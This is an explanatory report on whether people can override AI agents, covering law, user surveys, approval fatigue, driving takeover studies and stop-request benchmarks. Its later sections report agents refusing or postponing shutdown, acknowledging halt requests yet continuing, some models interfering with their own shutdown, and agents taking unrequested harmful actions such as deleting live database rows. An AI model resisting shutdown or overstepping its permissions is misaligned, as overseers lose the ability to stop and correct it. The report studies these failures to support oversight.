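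The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn it from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise text among the member states dropped the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). But The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks could not start until the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form in December 2026.

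The AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, anyone badly affected by a high-risk decision can ask the deployer what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An explanation may help someone contest the decision, but it doesn't reverse it. The omnibus left Article 86's starting date at 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before then.

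None of these rights lets a rejected applicant switch off the lender's system. The closest option is to complain to a regulator, which Article 85 allows anyone to do, as Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* sets out. The EU's AI Office can order a company whose system it supervises to comply, and impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day it doesn't. The office must first send the company its preliminary findings, so this route is too slow for an emergency stop.

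### Withdrawal by a developer or an organisation

Developers also decide how far their models should accept human control. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and human agency is another of the five. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that. They should do this within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight.

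The Model Spec leaves a model some room to conclude that an instruction doesn't express what the user wants. This helps with "pay the builder", where the user may have left out the sum, but an instruction to stop should be an exception. A model could make another payment while it waits for the user to confirm that they meant it. The Model Spec is also a company policy that OpenAI can revise, so it gives users less security than a payment block at the bank.

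An organisation can deliberately limit its staff's use of an AI system so that they decide unaided, which Bhatt and Sargeant call "algorithmic resignation". The organisation, rather than the system, decides beforehand when staff may not use it and builds those limits into the software.

One possible criterion is the system's own uncertainty. When the system's confidence falls below a threshold the organisation has set, staff don't see its prediction. In an ordinary deferral, by contrast, the person may see the doubtful suggestion along with the case. Bhatt and Sargeant argue that showing people uncertain predictions would probably make their decisions worse.

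Organisations can also apply criteria that don't depend on the system's confidence. A law firm might allow ChatGPT for internal research but not for dealing with clients, or let paralegals use it for routine work but not let lawyers use it for legal advice. A hospital might give junior doctors more assistance than senior ones, although an overconfident senior doctor may also benefit from a second opinion. If an organisation finds a ban too strict, it can use a warning instead. For example, a content moderation tool could display a warning that its confidence is very low and suggest a manual review.

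Setting the criteria partly means deciding whose interests count. In one of Bhatt and Sargeant's examples, a hospital may favour an AI tool because it improves diagnosis, while an insurer worries about the cost of overuse. They also acknowledge that giving staff different access could lead to complaints of unequal treatment. Taking a useful tool away from a senior doctor overrules the doctor as well as the tool, so the organisation should give staff a way to challenge the criteria. Bhatt and Sargeant don't test whether their proposal improves decisions.

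### What people want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much control they would hand over to it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life and work. Each person answered questions about one task from each area, which gave 2,601 responses. People would hand over the entire task in 15.0% of responses and none of it in 16.0%.

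| Area | Would hand over the entire task | Would hand over none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |

People disagreed about whether to delegate personal finance to AI, so no single default for a bill-paying assistant would suit most households. Trust in the AI agent was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for trust and other factors. People who feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling wanted to delegate less, and that fear is unrelated to how often the system is right.

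Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who would delegate at least part of a task how they would like the AI to do it. In 48.0% of the 2,156 usable answers, people wanted the AI to carry out the task itself, and in 66.2% they wanted it to help or advise (some answers included both). In only 8.8% did they explicitly keep a right to review, approve, override or make the final decision. One person wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The 8.8% probably understates the demand for control, because nobody asked these people directly whether they wanted an override, and those who would delegate nothing never saw the question.

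Demand for control is much higher when researchers ask about it directly and people have just watched an agent act. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates used the OpenClaw agent for five everyday tasks and rated how much they would have liked it to ask first. The average rating was 4.65 out of 5 for emailing a professor, and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks, such as finding a document or planning a schedule. In a screening survey of 64 students, 42% were comfortable sharing control with an automated system, 33% preferred mostly manual control, and only 6% wanted to delegate fully.

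All 20 participants objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked first. It also arose over a minor action, when eight participants were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them. When asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews and 13 stronger confirmation prompts.

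The sample was a small group of students from one university who were new to agents that act for them. They may ask for fewer confirmations after clicking through a few hundred. Still, one student had told the agent to send the email as soon as it was written but thought it should have waited for a person to review it, so at least that student did not see the instruction as giving up the final decision.

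## Whether people notice when to step in

People often want an AI agent to ask before it acts, but a request for approval protects them only if they read it and can tell when to refuse. Someone who has approved dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code default to auto mode, which has software review an agent's actions in the user's place. Before the change, Anthropic tested whether people notice when to step in. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could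 run.

The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
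|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, they would have stopped six more commands, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. An inattentive person is therefore a poor backup for the software. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let 11% of commands through.

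The testers had no project or data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own work. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between separate groups of testers.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, using the kind of command the product is meant to block. Auto mode did much worse on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, so the gap between 13.6% and 89% may not hold when it is unclear what the user has permitted. The low figure for people is more informative, because the commands were supposed to be easy to recognise.

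Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

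### Commands and plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. The gap suggests that people engage with a request when they can judge it. The 3% rate alone doesn't show that they approve actions carelessly, because the other 97% may have been harmless.

A developer can tell from a plan whether the agent has understood the job, but a single command may reveal very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper analysed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request for approval didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both).

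It therefore seems better to ask people about a few larger decisions, in terms they understand. A household could review one list of the month's payments, with new accounts and unusual amounts at the top, instead of answering 20 separate requests.

A plan only describes what an agent intends to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its later actions. If a household approves an agent's list of payments, for example, software should then check that each payment matches the list.

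### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's February 2026 usage study found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they let it run without manual approval more often but also interrupt it more. Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

The agent also stops by itself to ask questions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

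These figures don't show whether either side stopped at the right moment. To find that out, researchers would need to know which turns contained a serious mistake and how many of those ended in a stop. If 10 turns in 100 contain a serious mistake, a user who interrupts nine times in those 100 turns might catch nine of the mistakes or none.

The reasons for stopping don't show whether people notice when to step in either. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of the time to get approval for an action. An agent can ask sensible questions about approaches and still delete the wrong file without asking. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the agent's questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

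The trend among users has other explanations. Experienced people may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also required approval for each action by default at the time, so new users had less reason to interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it.

In a separate sample of actions by agents other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. People may be supervising least where mistakes are hardest to spot. But less supervision can be reasonable if the agent improves. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session over a few months, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

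### Why people miss mistakes

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention when they have to approve many actions. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with approval fatigue. Tired users may also stop the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may keep approving an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver work, rather than because they trust it and want to give it more freedom. For example, an assistant shouldn't gain permission to pay tradesmen without asking just because the user approved each of the last 30 invoices within a second of seeing it.

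Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect even the first decision of the day, so reducing the number of requests won't necessarily help. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes students who followed robots away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. A related problem is anchoring, in which people who see the system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

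People who only supervise also lose situational awareness, their knowledge of what is happening around them and what it implies. A user who hasn't looked at a bill for a year may not remember whether the plumber came in March, and so can't tell whether the invoice is genuine. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that this loss of awareness can be unintentional, because people's minds wander when they supervise a monotonous task.

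Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about different ways an agent can fail. The users thought that the more severe failures would be harder to notice, but the study did not measure what people actually noticed.

Finally, people lose skills they don't practise. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a system can do by itself, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared they are for the rare case that the system can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same is happening to people who oversee AI agents. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, other uses of AI and users' own reports, so it is still unclear how fast these skills fade.

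They also describe how inattention could make agents worse. Developers often train AI systems on signals of user approval. If tired people approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could produce agents that write summaries that way, and people would then examine those summaries even less.

### Taking back control of a car

Researchers have measured lost awareness most precisely in automated driving. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, put 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a driving simulator. Some drove manually, some monitored an automated system, and others read newspaper articles or played Tetris on a tablet until the car asked them to take over. The table shows how long it took for 90% of drivers to react after a drive with heavy distraction.

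| Reaction | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|
| Looked at the road | 3–4 |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 |
| Looked at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 |

Many drivers were therefore in control of the car before they knew what was around it. The last two rows are at least four seconds apart, and in four seconds a car at the simulator's speed of 120 km/h travels more than 130 metres. Under the UN regulation on motorway automation, a car usually gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it starts to stop by itself. A driver could respond within that time and still not have checked the mirrors. Even people monitoring the automated system reacted later than those who were driving.

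The same problem arises when an agent hands a job back to its user. A click on "take over" shows that the user is present, but they may still not know which bills the agent has already paid.

Other studies report much shorter times. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages for individual groups of drivers ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most of the situations were urgent, and an average doesn't show how long the slow drivers took, whereas the figures from Kuehn and colleagues include all but the slowest 10%.

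Drivers holding a device such as a phone or tablet took 1.33 seconds longer to take control. Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they were given more time, so a slow response doesn't always mean that the person couldn't have responded faster. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a test of 26 drivers without time pressure. Those reading a newspaper took longer than those monitoring the car, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton argue that designers should allow for this variation and not rely on averages. If a user usually answers within an hour but sometimes takes two days, a bill-paying assistant should ask at least two days before the bill is due.

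People can keep their eyes on a task and still not realize that they need to step in. *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, by Victor and Tivesten, describes a test-track study in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Although the drivers had received reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the object, not understanding that they had to act. Similarly, a user might read a forged invoice and approve it, assuming that the assistant has checked the account number.

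Attention also declines over weeks of use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, followed drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. After a month, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

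Someone who takes over a household's bills from an AI system usually has hours to catch up, whereas a driver who takes over from an automated car has seconds. The extra time helps only if the user spends it checking what has happened.

### Showing people what they are approving

Better approval requests can reduce mistakes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In one case, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine.

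Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers divided them into four groups, which saw different amounts of information.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
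| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from the extra information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After adjustment, stating it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

The best version took twice as long as the short description, and people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably miss more in daily use, where unsafe requests are rare and people have less reason to stay alert. Detailed requests therefore work better for a few important decisions than for every action.

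Whether a question is worth asking can depend on how many mistakes the user catches. If a bill-paying assistant is 90% sure of a payment, a wrong payment costs 50 pounds and a question costs 2 pounds, asking saves money only if the user catches more than 40% of the mistakes. The people who saw a short description caught 45%, just above that threshold. Anthropic's testers were far below it after 50 requests.

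### Asking less often

Developers can reduce the number of approval requests by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where its actions can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in Claude Code. A sandbox doesn't help with payments, though, because a payment has to take effect outside it.

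Software can also review every action and call on the user only for some. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of supervising an assistant. The 113 participants had no background in software, and each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

- People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.
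- In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the person, including all seven overreaching ones. These people blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions.
- The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first group.

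Machine review cut the number of approval requests from 18 to 10 but didn't make people more careful with the rest. The model flagged every overreaching action, yet people still approved 46% of them. The whole study took participants only about 11 minutes, so approval fatigue had little time to develop. Fewer requests might help more over a working day.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, because Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, even if the user might have welcomed it. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. It is harder to explain why 21% of that group, and 48% of those asked in the third group, let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling.

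### Reasons, practice and planted mistakes

To counter anchoring and automation bias, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before they approve. For example, a user could enter the price they agreed with the builder by phone before the assistant displays the invoice. If they enter 200 pounds and the invoice is for 240, they will notice the difference, even though the assistant had no record of the call.

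Research on earlier AI advice systems supports this kind of exercise, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test it on people who oversee agents. They also mention early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. A household would probably tolerate an extra step for a builder's invoice but not for every electricity bill.

Practice without AI is meant to preserve skill, which is why airline pilots sometimes fly by hand, as The Straits Times notes. In the driving studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people took back control a full second faster the second time. This shows that a rehearsal helps, but not whether occasional practice preserves a skill for years. A user who pays the bills by hand one month a year would at least find out whether they still know how to log in to the bank and cancel a payment.

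Developers or employers can also plant known mistakes to check whether reviewers are paying attention. If they plant mistakes in five invoices, a reviewer who usually catches 13.6% of mistakes has a 48% chance of missing all five, while one who catches 80% has a 0.03% chance. Flagging reviewers who miss all five would therefore identify many inattentive reviewers and almost never flag a careful one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed mistake with a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance instead.

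### Does machine review replace the user's authority?

A machine reviewer that can only block an action or refer it to the user adds a safeguard without taking decisions away from the user, but one that can also approve actions makes decisions the user never sees. For example, a user who requested an airport ride might still want the assistant to ask before paying for it.

In Yan's study, outcomes matched the preferences people had stated beforehand about as often with machine review (74.1% of cases) as when people approved every action (75.2%). Participants reported high control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least overreach, so their sense of control is a poor measure of how well they are protected.

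Machines can be better than people at enforcing a rule the user has already set. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that traces where the contents of a file came from. When it could block actions without consulting anyone, the share of attacks that caused an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. The monitor was enforcing the user's own instruction to send only totals, so the user still had authority.

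Users of Claude Code's auto mode can add their own prohibitions and switch the mode off. Auto mode is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but users who want to take one can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. However, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, so people who never change the setting let the company decide which actions they will be asked about.

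Without machine review, many of these people approved almost everything. They could refuse a dangerous command but seldom did, so machine review may protect their interests better than their own approvals did. But people who are rarely asked to decide have even less reason to follow what the agent is doing, and may be less prepared when they are asked.

A household could let software check every payment for signs of fraud and still keep some decisions for itself. The software can compare an account number with past payments far more reliably than a tired person can. But payment records can't show whether the father should lend his nephew 500 pounds, so the software should leave that decision to him.

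## Testing that an override works

Suppose someone presses "stop" while an AI assistant is paying their household's bills, and no more payments go out. The assistant may have obeyed, the bank may have refused its payments, or there may have been nothing left to pay. The household needs to know which happened, because only the bank's refusal would protect it if the assistant ignored the next stop.

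*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sets a standard for interruptibility under which people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls. Testing whether an agent meets this standard, and testing its own deferrals, involves four separate questions.

| Question | What to measure |
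|---|---|
| Does the system defer when it should? | Missed deferrals (the share of cases needing a question in which it acted anyway) and needless deferrals (the share of other cases in which it asked) |
| Does it stop when told? | The share of stop requests it follows, and how many new actions it attempts after receiving one |
| Does the surrounding software enforce the stop? | Time to halt, actions that take effect after the request, and permissions left alive |
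| Can the person use the control in time? | The share of harmful actions people stop while they still can, and how long they take |

Time to halt is the time between the person pressing the button and the last action taking effect. Suppose the user presses "stop" at 10:00:00 and the app displays "stopped" one second later, but the bank accepts payments at 10:00:04 and 10:00:09. The time to halt is nine seconds, and two actions took effect after the request. If another agent can still read the household's email an hour later, one permission is still active.

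### Missed and needless questions

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks that strong models could already solve. In each, they removed, blurred or contradicted three to five facts that the agent needed. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about one of those facts. The benchmark scores the questions as follows:

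precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = missing facts the agent asked about / all missing facts

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and uncovers four of five missing facts has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

Ask-F1 treats missed questions and needless questions as equally bad. Suppose an assistant should ask about ten payments, each wrong payment costs 50 pounds and each question costs 2. One assistant asks about five of the ten and gets the other five wrong, which costs 260 pounds. Another asks 20 questions, half of them needless, and gets every payment right, which costs 40 pounds. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%. A household should therefore count missed and needless questions separately and multiply each count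 by its own cost.

The test should also be designed so that the agent can discover only during the work that facts are missing. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of a database task but no access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A test that puts every ambiguity in the opening instruction would not show whether an agent notices a problem on page three of an invoice.

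Models have improved quickly at this. In early December 2026, the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder at 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. These scores appear to be the percentage of tasks each model solved within three attempts, so they don't penalise needless questions.

Needless questions are still common. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% were unrelated to the task's requirements. Some of the 53% may have been confirmations that the user wanted. The simulated users added details that were not in the task in 78% of their answers and contradicted the task in 9%. If testers don't write the answers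 in advance, a good question may lead to a bad result.

### Leaving important decisions to the user

An AI system can be the wrong party to make a decision even when it knows all the relevant facts. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants leave important life decisions to the user. In each of 500 requests, a simulated user asks the assistant to make such a decision and promises to act on the answer. In early trials, assistants consistently left the decision to the user, so the researchers added a reason for the assistant to decide, such as the user's stress.

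Another model scored each reply by deducting points for faults. The 25 models tested, released between February 2024 and August 2025, averaged 39.2%. Scores ranged from 2.1% for GPT-4.1-mini to 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. The assistants typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action.

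These are averages of points, so 39.2% doesn't mean that the assistants left 39.2% of decisions to the user. A low score isn't always a fault, because the user had asked the assistant to decide. The test covers a single reply, and none of the assistants could carry out its own advice. An agent with access to a bank account also needs to be tested on whether it acts on decisions the user hasn't handed over.

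### ShutdownMod

*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, tests whether AI agents stop when told. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers take a record of an agent's work on a task.
2. They cut the record at a chosen point.
3. They insert a stop request and record how the model under test responds.

The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature, which confirms that the operator sent it.

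The records came from 50 tasks or sessions in each of three settings. SWE-bench Verified has bugs to fix in real software, Terminal-Bench 2 has varied command-line tasks, and SWE-chat has real conversations between developers and coding agents. With seven models, six stop scenarios and ten positions in each record, the planned total was 63,000 evaluations.

A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to continue the task. The overall non-compliance rates were 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

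| Model | Non-compliance, SWE-bench | Non-compliance, Terminal-Bench | Non-compliance, SWE-chat | Clear stops, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 73.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
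| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% |

The last column is lower than the non-compliance rates imply because some replies neither stopped nor continued the work. These replies, many of them empty or malformed, were counted separately and made up 2.4%, 6.0% and 1.9% of responses in the three settings. Models clearly stopped in 96.8%, 90.3% and 96.7% of cases. An unclear reply is less worrying than a refusal, but it leaves a household that has just pressed "stop" unsure whether the system has stopped.

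The six scenarios were a direct request, a manager's emergency halt, a production failure, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a nearly exhausted budget. Non-compliance was lowest for the cancelled task in every setting, but the scenario where it was highest varied. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply with 27.5% of production-failure requests and 3.5% of direct ones. On SWE-chat, it failed to comply with 18.2% of direct requests. A test that used only one wording could easily miss the scenario where a model complies least.

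The position in the record also mattered, but not consistently. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% near the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. On SWE-chat, it hardly changed.

### Why the models did not stop

A separate model sorted the non-compliant responses by the reason the agent gave.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
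|---|---|---|---|
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Accepts the request but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other | 7.8% | 9.3% | 17.1% |

These labels describe what the agents wrote, which may not be what caused their behaviour. For example, after being told to stop in a budget warning, Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In almost a fifth of the non-compliant responses in SWE-chat, the agent agreed to stop but chose the wrong option, which looks more like confusion about the controls than resistance.

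Doubt about who sent the request can't explain every case of non-compliance. Of the non-compliant responses, 25.1% on SWE-bench, 11.4% on Terminal-Bench and 60.8% on SWE-chat came after the software had confirmed the signature. In one of these responses, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it.

Models checked the signature in most SWE-chat cases, which makes the 60.8% less alarming. They failed to comply in about 1.1% of the cases where the check succeeded and about 2.0% of the others. The models chose whether to check, so this difference doesn't prove that checking makes them more likely to comply.

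When agents failed to comply, they explicitly postponed or refused in 70.5% of cases on SWE-chat, but only 17% on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench. In most of the other cases, the agent issued its next command. A household that looks only for a message saying "I won't stop" would miss these cases.

### Genuine and unauthorised stop requests

The researchers also ran the test without any way to verify a request. Some models then ignored many genuine requests, while others obeyed requests from people with no authority to stop them.

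| Model, on Terminal-Bench without verification | Genuine requests not followed | Unauthorised requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

A model that resists override requests from impostors also tends to resist them from its own user. The trade-off is not absolute, since DeepSeek did fairly well with both. A test should include requests from impostors as well as genuine ones, because a model that stops for anybody would get a perfect score on genuine requests alone.

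Verification seems to help with genuine requests, but the published comparison overstates the benefit. In the runs without verification, the researchers counted every reply that didn't clearly stop as non-compliant, but in the main runs, which used verification, they counted unclear replies separately. A fairer comparison uses only the rate of clear stops. On Terminal-Bench, that rate was higher with verification for Qwen (73.9%, versus 52.5% without) and Fable 5 (93.9% versus 77.0%), but lower for DeepSeek (71.5% versus 93.3%). The main runs used only genuine requests, so they don't show whether verification protects against unauthorised ones.

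For a household, ignoring a request to stop is usually a worse error than pausing unnecessarily, which is another reason to let an assistant obey a doubtful request to pause but require stronger proof before it resumes.

*ShutdownMod* tests how a model responds to a request, but not whether it would try to prevent one. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that other researchers have found some models interfering with their own shutdown, at rates that vary greatly with the scenario.

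### Whether the software enforces the stop

An agent can acknowledge a stop request and keep working. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a routine server check and told them to halt partway through. The agents didn't stop in any of the 40 runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average. In the 20 runs where the halt arrived as a message in the conversation, the agents acknowledged it every time and finished the job anyway. A tester should therefore record acknowledgements and actions separately.

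In a later experiment with six models, most of them now old, agents stopped on request in 28 of 120 runs (23%). Munirathinam also tested software that ends the agent's run as soon as a request to halt appears. It stopped all 120 runs, with no further actions, and did not interrupt any of the 60 runs without a request. The software works equally well whether or not the model would have complied, because it doesn't rely on the model to stop. It cannot stop anything the agent does outside the part of the program that the software controls.

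Khan's work on agent frameworks supplies four pass-or-fail conditions for such software:

- While the agent waits for approval, no action that needs the user's permission takes effect.
- An action that the user rejects never takes effect.
- After a pause, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the user sees that the run has stopped or timed out, nothing further takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer cancel it, such as when the bank accepts a payment. Developers can check these conditions with a simple script in place of a language model, so the tests need little compute and give the same result each time. They should also check that approved actions go ahead, because software that blocked everything would meet all four conditions.

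Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for one framework to find out when actions bypassed an approval pause. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that depended on the approval did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions in later steps. The failure depended entirely on how the workflow was arranged, so testing many arrangements reveals more than testing the same one repeatedly.

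Permissions that are still active after an override are harder to count because work can be in transit. Zhu and Wang describe two services that each correctly report that nothing is pending, one just before it sends a message and the other just before it accepts that message. Neither report includes the message, so a tester has to match everything one service sent against everything the other received.

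The checking software can also be faulty. Zhu and Wang tested theirs on 44 records to which they had added errors, and it rejected them all. A household's tester could similarly leave one permission active on purpose and confirm that the test detects it.

### Whether the person can use it in time

A working override only helps if the user notices the problem and can reach the control. The professional testers could have refused every dangerous command planted in their work, but they approved most of them. The Meta director saw at once that her agent was deleting her email, but she had to run to another computer to stop it.

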